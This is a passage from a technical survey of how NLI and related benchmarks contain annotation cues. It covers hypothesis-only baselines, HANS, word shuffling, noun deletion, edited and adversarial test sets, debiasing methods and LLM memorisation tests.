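Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypothesis, and Poliak and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM on it. Later papers repeated the test with pretrained models, including *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) and *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023).

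| Hypothesis-only classifier | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| Words and word pairs (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| Two-way LSTM (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| RoBERTa-base (Srikanth and Rudinger) | 70 | |
| T5, large (Elazar and colleagues) | | 61.7 |

A hypothesis-only score is a lower limit on how well the cues predict the label, because another classifier may find more of them. The score can also be low because training happened to go poorly. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small ELECTRA reached 61.6% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, less than the simple word-pair classifier, although it scored 89.4% when it also had the premise.

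A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can learn what words mean as well as quirks of the dataset. Poliak and colleagues tested such classifiers on ten datasets and, on six, did better than always guessing the most common label. In one of the six, each hypothesis states that someone or something was sentient. The classifier correctly labeled this true of "experts" and false of "the campaign", which requires only knowing what the words mean. By contrast, a classifier trained on SNLI can learn to treat "sleeping" as a sign that a hypothesis is false, although nothing about the world makes sentences with that word false.

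### Easy and hard items

These results show that a system could ignore the premise, but not that systems trained on both sentences do. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into *easy* items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and *hard* items, which it had got wrong. They then retrained three task-specific networks on the full training data. ESIM, one of the three, scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy items and 71.3% on its hard ones. On MNLI's matched genres, it scored 86.2% on easy items and 59.3% on hard ones.

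Gururangan and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated these networks. But a system that relied only on the simple classifier's cues would get every hard item wrong, so ESIM must have used the premise for many of them, or cues that the classifier missed.

In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with pretrained models and a stricter split. They collected patterns of up to three words, possibly with gaps, that occur at least 50 times in the training hypotheses and mostly with one label. An item is easy if every pattern in its hypothesis points to the correct label, and hard if every pattern points to a wrong one. In one hard item, the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair". The label is entailment, but "no" occurs with contradiction 82.7%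 of the time.

| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 97.7 | 68.2 | 93.9 | 65.6 |
| BERT-base | 98.2 | 71.2 | 95.2 | 75.0 |
| XLNet-base | 98.0 | 73.6 | 96.3 | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 98.9 | 75.8 | 96.5 | 81.4 |

From ESIM to RoBERTa, the gap between scores on easy and hard items narrowed from 29.5 points to 23.1 on SNLI and from 28.3 to 15.1 on the mismatched genres of MNLI. Scores rose on both kinds of item, but much more on the hard ones, where there was more room to improve.

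The results look less impressive when measured by error counts. On MNLI, RoBERTa makes a little over half as many errors as ESIM on both the easy and the hard items. On SNLI, it makes about half as many on the easy items but three quarters as many on the hard ones. Pretraining made the models better at the task, but there is little sign that it made them less dependent on cues. The hard sets are also small. SNLI's has only 327 items, so the 2.2-point gap between XLNet and RoBERTa on it may be due to chance.

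Removing the cues from the training data helps a little on hard items but lowers the overall score. Liu, Zheng and colleagues dropped every SNLI training example with a pattern that pointed to one label more than 80% of the time, which removed about a third of the data. ESIM's score on hard items rose from 68.2 to 70.9, while its score on the whole test set fell from 87.6 to 86.2. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that such filtering can create new cues. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" makes that word a sign of the other two labels.

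### A near-human score that vanished

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a dataset whose main cues they could cancel exactly. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate assumptions, and the system must choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

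BERT-large scored 77.0% in the best of 20 runs, close to the 79.8% average for people without training. Its median score was 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn. The best score was surprising because the task seems to require facts not included in the items, such as how redirection relates to monopoly.

The wording of the two assumptions often gave away the answer. In 64% of the items, only one assumption contains the word "not", and choosing that one is right 61% of the time. Given only the assumptions, without the claim or reason, BERT reached 71.2% accuracy in its best run. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler networks did, so it had evidently also learned subtler word combinations.

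They then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every assumption is now right once and wrong once, so its wording gives no clue to the answer. BERT, trained on the original items, scored 50.4% on average and 53.3% at best on the balanced test set. Guessing gives 50%.

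Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair conclusion about the networks they tested, but those networks were fine-tuned on only 1,210 arguments, in which using the cues was an easier way to find the answer. The result does not show what BERT could learn from a larger training set without the cues.

### When the premise changes

Srikanth and Rudinger argued that the same caution applies to NLI. They took SNLI items that a classifier could label from the hypothesis alone or from simple word counts, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks an ox through a green field, but follows from the new one, in which an ox carries her through the Sahara.

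A RoBERTa-base model trained on ordinary SNLI predicted the new label for 76% to 90% of items in five of the six possible label changes, even though the hypotheses kept their old cues. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, it predicted the new label for only 42% of items. Each percentage is based on 50 items.

Elazar and colleagues got a less reassuring result on MNLI with a cruder change. They replaced each premise with one from another random item, which makes the pair neutral, and counted how often a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed its answer. BERT-base changed its answer 74.6% of the time and RoBERTa-large 69.8%. Across twelve fine-tuned models, the rate ranged from 47% to 82%. On RTE, where the hypothesis alone reveals much less about the answer, every model changed its answer between 97% and 100% of the time.

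The two findings are compatible if a model uses the premise when it is relevant to the hypothesis and relies on the cues when it is not, though the datasets also differed. Elazar and colleagues repaired this weakness by adding randomly matched pairs, labelled neutral, to the training data. T5-large then changed its answer 99.7% of the time, up from 71.5%, and its ordinary MNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%. However, a model could pass this test just by detecting that the two sentences share no words.

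### Shuffling the words

If a system understands a sentence, shuffling the words should usually make its answers worse. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took GLUE examples that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had classified correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. Accuracy on these examples fell from 100% to 50.7% on CoLA, which is chance. That drop is expected because CoLA asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. Accuracy fell only to 75.7% on RTE, and to between 83% and 89% on QQP, MRPC, SST-2 and QNLI.

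These figures should be discounted somewhat, because half of the examples had the answer "no" or its equivalent, so a model that answered "no" to every shuffled example would score 50% on most of these tasks. On SST-2, which consists of film reviews, people can also often tell the answer after the words are shuffled, since a sentence containing "thrilling" and "performances" is probably praise in any order.

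In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in both sentences of each MNLI pair in 100 different ways. RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of the pairs, but random guessing would almost always be right at least once in 100 tries. A more informative result is that, when RoBERTa had labelled the original pair correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. The figure for three older networks without Transformers was 77% to 84%, so RoBERTa was somewhat more sensitive to word order.

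Two NLI specialists labelled 200 of the sentence pairs with shuffled words and got 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues had picked only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, which biases the comparison in RoBERTa's favour, but the low human scores still show that the pairs were hard to read.

RoBERTa did not need to label shuffled sentences correctly to do well on normal ones. Sinha and colleagues retrained it with an extra term that rewarded uncertain predictions on sentence pairs whose words had been shuffled. The share of MNLI pairs for which the model correctly labelled at least one shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs was 90.8%, compared with 90.5% before.

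### Deleting the nouns

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed whole classes of words from MNLI. BERT-base trained on normal MNLI scored 83.7% on the dev set, 69.8% with every noun deleted from it, and 52.9% with only nouns and verbs left. When trained on text without nouns and tested on normal text, it still scored 80.7%.

Some sentence pairs can still be understood after their nouns are removed. BERT correctly found a contradiction between "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a", and a person might too, because "every" conflicts with "not all" whatever the missing nouns were. Accuracy on text without nouns is therefore not a pure measure of cues in the data.

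The effect of deleting nouns varies greatly between benchmarks. On the first round of ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to make a strong model answer wrongly, deleting the nouns lowered RoBERTa-large's score from 73.8% to 43.7%. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022), RoBERTa-base kept high scores on MRPC and SST-2 after the nouns were deleted from the test data, and lost the most on CoLA, MNLI and STS-B.

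### The same tests on LLMs

A large language model might also label a damaged MNLI pair correctly because it has memorised the original, since its training text may include the benchmark. To distinguish memorisation from the use of cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight LLMs alongside fine-tuned encoders. Four of the LLMs had downloadable weights and four ran on their providers' servers.

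Systems start from different scores, so they calculated how much of its above-chance performance each one keeps:

R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (normal score − chance)

RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on normal MNLI and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so R, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains, is 39.5/54.5, or 72%. An R of zero means that accuracy has fallen to chance.

| System | MNLI, normal accuracy | R without nouns, MNLI | R without nouns, ANLI |
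|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly keeps 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, has nearly equal figures on the two benchmarks, but it is a single model, tested on 400 items per task.

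Damaged text pushes LLMs towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs with the nouns removed. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest-scoring answer, which raised DeepSeek's R from 22% to 49%. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 return no answer scores, so their figures lack this correction and may be too low.

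### Testing for memorisation

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways. They prompted Qwen3.8-27B to restore a hidden word in each item, measured the probability the models assigned to each item's rarest tokens, and searched the public pretraining text of an earlier OLMo model for exact 13-word matches.

None of the three checks suggested that MNLI was the more familiar benchmark. Qwen restored words from ANLI about as often as from MNLI. The search found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, which come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of MNLI's. It rarely found long hypotheses from either benchmark. If familiar text made a model robust, performance should have dropped less on ANLI than on MNLI when the text was damaged, but it dropped more.

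Comparing individual items also showed that those whose premises were in the pretraining text were no more robust to damage than the others. Of 80 comparisons across models and kinds of damage, seven showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, compared with about four expected by chance.

Cues explained the results better than memorisation did, at least for Qwen and the two OLMo models. When nouns were removed from MNLI, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others. This advantage reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes "not", "no" and "never". The models on providers' servers mostly showed no such effect on MNLI, and memorisation remains possible for them because their training data are secret.

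### New items with and without cues

The most direct test used sentences that none of the models could have trained on. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other LLMs write the hypotheses. The LLMs followed MNLI's instructions and examples for 168 items and were told to avoid the known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for another 148. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended answers, and only items where they agreed with the intended answer were kept.

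| | MNLI style (168 items) | Without cues (148 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only classifier | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| LLMs, normal accuracy | 98–100 | 93–98 |
| R without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| R with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

The ranges cover all eight LLMs, except in the last row, which leaves out Grok. Without nouns, every model kept more on the MNLI-style items than on the items without cues. With only nouns and verbs left, every model tested kept less on the MNLI-style items. Memorisation cannot produce this pattern on new sentences, but cues in words like "not" would. The difference is small for some models (53% against 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so the evidence is mainly that the models agree.

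A model can also do well without the evidence passage because it already knows the answer. This probably happened with five LLMs on yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. They kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without any passage, although the questions contained no useful cues.

The LLMs still had a normal accuracy of 93% to 98% on the items without cues, so they could draw the inference without that help. A score inflated by cues therefore does not show that a model lacks this ability. A correct answer on MNLI counts the same whether the system compared the sentences or relied on what it had learned about how crowd workers write.

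However, the new items are easier than MNLI. Most have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers is a native speaker of English. Discarding items where volunteers disagreed with the intended label also removed many doubtful cases. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report these scores only for LLMs, so they don't show how BERT or RoBERTa would do on the same sentences.

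## Tests on which the cues fail: HANS, adversarial NLI and edited examples

Deleting words from MNLI examples shows how much of a network's score can come from cues alone, but it also makes the sentences hard for people to read. A *challenge set* instead uses complete sentences on which a known cue suggests the wrong label, so a careful reader can still label them correctly but a network that relies on the cue will fail.

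### HANS: when the premise contains the hypothesis

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot use word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis as a cue. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains the words of the hypothesis, and built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test three versions of this rule.

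| Rule | The premise entails... | Premise and hypothesis on which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." |

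Training on MNLI favors such rules, because 2,158 training pairs support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can learn a separate rule for those pairs and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine freely, because a network could otherwise reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" as implausible without comparing it with the premise. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%.

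| Network | MNLI test | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (follows the grammatical tree) | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT-base | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

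All four networks answered "entailment" almost every time. The decomposable model could not have answered differently because it ignores word order, but ESIM, whose LSTMs process the words in order, did no better. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. However, the crowd workers did about equally well on the entailed half (75%) and the non-entailed half (77%), so they were not following the overlap rule.

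Larger pretrained networks do much better. Chien and Kalita found in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) that BERT-large got 83.4% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right and BERT-base 54.7%, although the two were only 1.7 points apart on MNLI. BERT-large still got only 31.4% of the subsequence pairs and 44.7% of the constituent pairs right. Given a sentence of the form "A happened, or B happened", it always concluded that B happened.

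Their BERT-base score of 54.7% is also far above the 16% that McCoy and colleagues reported for a network of the same kind.

### One hundred BERTs

A gap of that size can come from the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

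| Accuracy over 100 runs | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI dev set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, not entailed: overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| of which subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| HANS, not entailed: subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, not entailed: constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The 100 runs agreed on most individual MNLI items. All were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 dev pairs, and all were wrong on 526.

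The MNLI score could not have revealed the difference on HANS. Pairs that contradict the overlap rule make up about 0.07% of the MNLI training set. The same share of the dev set would be six or seven pairs, so a network that gets all of them wrong loses less than 0.1 points. A high MNLI score therefore shows how a network handles common kinds of sentence pair, but how it handles rare kinds depends partly on the seed.

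McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different weight settings fit MNLI equally well and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. It reports that sorting the 100 networks by their score on the overlap pairs gives nearly the same two groups as sorting them by the low-loss region their weights lie in.

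Comparing models on HANS therefore requires more than one run of each, since 16% and 54.7% are both within the range of scores that a single training recipe produces. But luck explains only part of BERT-base's failure, because even its best run on the overlap pairs was barely better than guessing, and no run scored nearly as high on the subsequence or constituent pairs.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

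In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied why pretrained networks do better on such tests. They fine-tuned each network for 20 epochs with five seeds. For their second challenge set, PAWS-QQP, they trained the networks on QQP. The set contains 677 pairs of questions with nearly the same words, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

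| Network | MNLI dev | HANS, all pairs | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Always answering "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so the networks without pretraining learned nothing useful for it. Pretraining, more text, larger models and longer fine-tuning all helped. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI stopped rising after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. Three epochs is a common choice for MNLI, and stopping when the dev score levels off would miss most of this gain.

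To find the source of the improvement, Tu and colleagues removed the neutral and contradictory MNLI training pairs with the most word overlap. When the cut reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained networks fell to near chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random examples made no difference. Pretraining therefore helped the networks learn from the few training pairs that break the overlap rule, but did not make them immune to it. Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailed pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, and the HANS study counts 261, evidently because the two groups matched words differently. Both numbers are a tiny share of MNLI's training set.

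Pretraining did little for PAWS-QQP because QQP has only 247 comparable counterexamples, and they are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained networks directly on 11,990 challenge examples, all of them soon reached 100% on HANS, whose short sentences come from a few templates, but they struggled to reach 90% on PAWS-QQP.

### Adding the missing examples

To test whether the failures came from gaps in MNLI, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen retrained their networks on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, about 8% of MNLI's size. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS and ESIM at least 99%, and neither lost accuracy on MNLI. The decomposable model reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs because it cannot represent word order.

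Perfect scores on familiar templates may only mean that the networks memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also held some back. The results for BERT were uneven:

- It got 100% of the swapped subjects and objects right without having trained on any, up from 0%.
- On a separate set of short comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%. On longer ones it rose only from 26% to 33%.
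- On passive sentences, its accuracy on *entailed* pairs fell from 100% to 0%. The added data contained only passives with the label "non-entailment", and BERT apparently learned that passives are never entailed.

The last result is a new shortcut, created by the repair.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, introduced a method for diagnosing why a network fails a challenge set. They train the network on the original dataset, continue training it on a small sample of the challenge set, and test it on both. If it does well on both, the original data lacked variety. If its scores don't change, the weakness probably lies in the network. If its score on the original test falls, the two datasets conflict in some way.

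| Challenge set | How it differs from the original | After a small dose |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | gap closes |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | gap closes |
| Spelling errors | a misspelt word | gap stays |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | gap stays, but it was small |
| Numerical reasoning | new pairs about quantities | gap closes, MNLI accuracy falls |
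| Adversarial SQuAD | a misleading sentence added to the passage | about 60% of the gap closes, SQuAD score falls |

For ESIM, 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of MNLI's training set, closed more than 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation. But closing the gap does not always mean that a network has learned the skill being tested. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples, and three simple rules solve over 80% of the numerical set. For example, 35% of the set's hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

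Liu and colleagues tested only task-specific networks, but *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a study of inference from tables, found a tradeoff in RoBERTa-large too. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 300 edited examples raised its score on difficult edited items and lowered it on the original tests.

### Training against a known cue

A developer who knows the cue can instead change the training loss. In *product-of-experts* training, a weak classifier learns only the cue, for example from hypotheses alone. During training, its probabilities multiply those of the main network:

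P(label) ∝ P(label | main network) × P(label | cue classifier)

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping", the cue classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and each other label 0.05, and the main network gives all three labels equal probability. The normalized product of the two predictions is then the same as the cue classifier's prediction. If the pair is a contradiction, the loss is 0.11 instead of the 1.10 it would be without the cue classifier, and the main network learns little from the example. If the label is entailment, the loss is 3.00 and the network learns much more. The developer discards the cue classifier after training.

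In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) applied this method to a small ELECTRA model on SNLI. Test accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of predictions matching those of a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. The debiased model still had trouble with negation and numbers.

This is weak evidence that the network came to rely less on cues. Even a network that is always right agrees with a hypothesis-only classifier whenever that classifier is right, which Mathew gives as 45.8% of the time in one place and 57.7% in another. Unlike the formula above, the method reduces the weight of every pair on which the cue classifier is confident, including those it gets wrong. Tu and colleagues found that networks learn from these counterexamples. They also note that most debiasing methods require the developer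 to know the cue beforehand and tend to lower ordinary accuracy somewhat while raising accuracy on challenge sets.

### Editing the test items

HANS's template sentences about doctors and lawyers are unlike anything in MNLI, so unfamiliar text could explain some of the failure. Editing existing items keeps the text familiar. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers edit either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs, changing only what was needed to make a different label apply. With the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field". Other workers checked the new labels.

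| BERT-base, trained on | Original pairs | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 1,670 original and 6,600 revised pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| All of SNLI | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Accuracy fell most when the premise changed, because the label changed while the cues in the hypothesis stayed the same. Compared with training on the same number of ordinary pairs, training on revised pairs raised accuracy by 20 points on revised premises and lowered it by 4.3 points on the original test. The gain was measured on edits of the same kind as those in the training data.

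Better evidence comes from film reviews that workers rewrote from positive to negative or the reverse. Training on both originals and rewrites improved BERT's results on text from other sources. It scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, against 80.0% when trained on the same number of reviews, all original, and gained about four points on tweets and on Yelp reviews.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses a limit of such edits mathematically. If several features of a review indicate its sentiment and the workers always change the same one, the others appear with both labels in the edited data. A classifier could then learn to ignore those other features, although they are evidence of sentiment.

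Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts do the editing, usually the people who had made the dataset. A *contrast set* is a test item and one or more slightly edited versions, which typically have a different answer. In one, the claim that pupils should wear uniforms becomes a claim that schools should ban them, so the unchanged argument that uniforms emphasise social divisions now supports the claim. Most edits took one to three minutes.

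On ten datasets, none of them for NLI, the best available models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets, answering items they had not written.

| Dataset | Model | Model: original, edited | People: original, edited | Sets with every answer right (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | BERT | 93.8, 84.2 | 94.3, 93.9 | 77.8 |
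| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | RoBERTa | 90.3, 85.7 | 91.5, 90.3 | 78.8 |
| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | XLNet | 70.5, 55.4 | 95.2, 88.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (applying a stated cause and effect) | RoBERTa | 47.7, 32.5 | 76.0, 73.0 | 17.6 |

The models' scores fell more than people's did on every dataset. On Quoref, however, people lost 6.8 points, so harder questions may explain nearly half of XLNet's loss there. BERT and RoBERTa handled the sentiment and argument edits fairly well, and failed much less severely than BERT did on HANS.

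### Adversarial NLI

Templates and edits test weaknesses that a researcher has thought of. To find new ones, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write examples for *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI). Each worker received a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other workers then checked the successful attempts, and only confirmed ones entered the dev and test sets.

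In one item, spectators at a rugby match chant the name of a goose that has run onto the pitch. It follows that they believed they knew its name, but RoBERTa predicted "neutral".

Nie and colleagues collected the data in three rounds. Workers wrote examples to fool BERT-large in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the other two, and the researchers added each round's data to the training set for the next round's models. The dataset has about 163,000 training pairs. The table shows test accuracy after training on SNLI, MNLI, all of ANLI and FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence.

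| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 |

In the last two rounds of ANLI, RoBERTa scored less than three points higher with the passage than without it. The hypothesis-only scores are well above the 33% expected from guessing, so ANLI also has some cues, though far weaker ones than SNLI's.

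### What a low adversarial score means

The test set for ANLI's first round contains only examples that BERT-large got wrong, so BERT-large scored 0% on it. Confirmed mistakes made up only 18% of the examples that workers wrote in that round, and 8% to 9% in the next two. An ANLI score is therefore not an estimate of how often a system goes wrong, even on sentences that people write to trick it.

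Selecting items that fool one model can also reverse the ranking of models. RoBERTa scored 20.4% on the third round of Adversarial NLI before training on it. BERT, trained on the first two rounds but not the third, scored 33.4%, although it is weaker on SNLI and MNLI. The workers had been looking for RoBERTa's mistakes, not BERT's. Gardner and colleagues did not use models when editing contrast sets, so that the items would not reflect the quirks of one model.

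The objection does not invalidate ANLI, however. No worker wrote examples against XLNet, yet even after training on all three rounds it got only about half of the last two rounds right. It may share many of RoBERTa's weaknesses, as both are pretrained Transformers fine-tuned on much the same data. Training on ANLI did not lower RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy and raised its score on the numerical reasoning set from 62.1% to 80.6%, so the workers' examples were useful beyond ANLI itself.

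Several LLMs have since overtaken the fine-tuned encoders on ANLI. In 2020, Williams, Thrush and Kiela's *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* cited a result in which GPT-3 did little better than chance. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis published the following averages over the three rounds. The RoBERTa model is the one Nie and colleagues released, and the LLMs were not trained on ANLI examples for the test.

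| System | ANLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 56.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 |

Only Grok reasoned before answering, and its score comes from a small sample. The comparison leaves out the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it probably understates what LLMs could do on ANLI by then. The LLMs also have an advantage over RoBERTa because the workers did not write their examples to fool them.

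A linguist who tagged all 3,200 dev items from the three rounds of adversarial NLI for Williams, Thrush and Kiela judged that around 60% required plausibility judgements or facts from outside the passage. Numbers were relevant to about 40% of the items in the first two rounds and 20% in the third. The linguist disagreed with the label on 2% to 3% of items, so label errors account for little of the remaining gap.

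At least one label is out of date, though. The passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name, and the hypothesis gives the film's age as both 41 and 15 years. The passage entailed the hypothesis in 2019, but a system that knows the current date should now reject it.

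## What pretrained encoders know about grammar and meaning

A low score on a challenge set has two possible explanations. When BERT treats "The judge called the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer called the judge", pretraining may have taught it nothing about subjects and objects, or it may have learned the difference but not used it after fine-tuning on MNLI, where word overlap rarely gives the wrong label. Scores after fine-tuning don't show which explanation is right, so researchers have also examined the pretrained network.

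### Reading properties out of a frozen network

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's internal vectors as input. The researcher freezes the network, runs sentences through it and trains only the probe to predict a property such as each word's part of speech. If the probe works on new sentences, the vectors contain information about that property.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight properties. Each probe received the vectors of only one or two stretches of a sentence, so information about the rest had to come from BERT. To find where each property appears, they first gave a probe only the input vectors and then let it use one more layer at a time. If sₗ is the probe's F1 with the layers up to l, the *expected layer* is

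Σ l (sₗ − sₗ₋₁) / Σ (sₗ − sₗ₋₁), summed over the layers from 1 up

With invented scores of 80, 86, 89 and 90, the gains are 6, 3 and 1, and the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 1.5.

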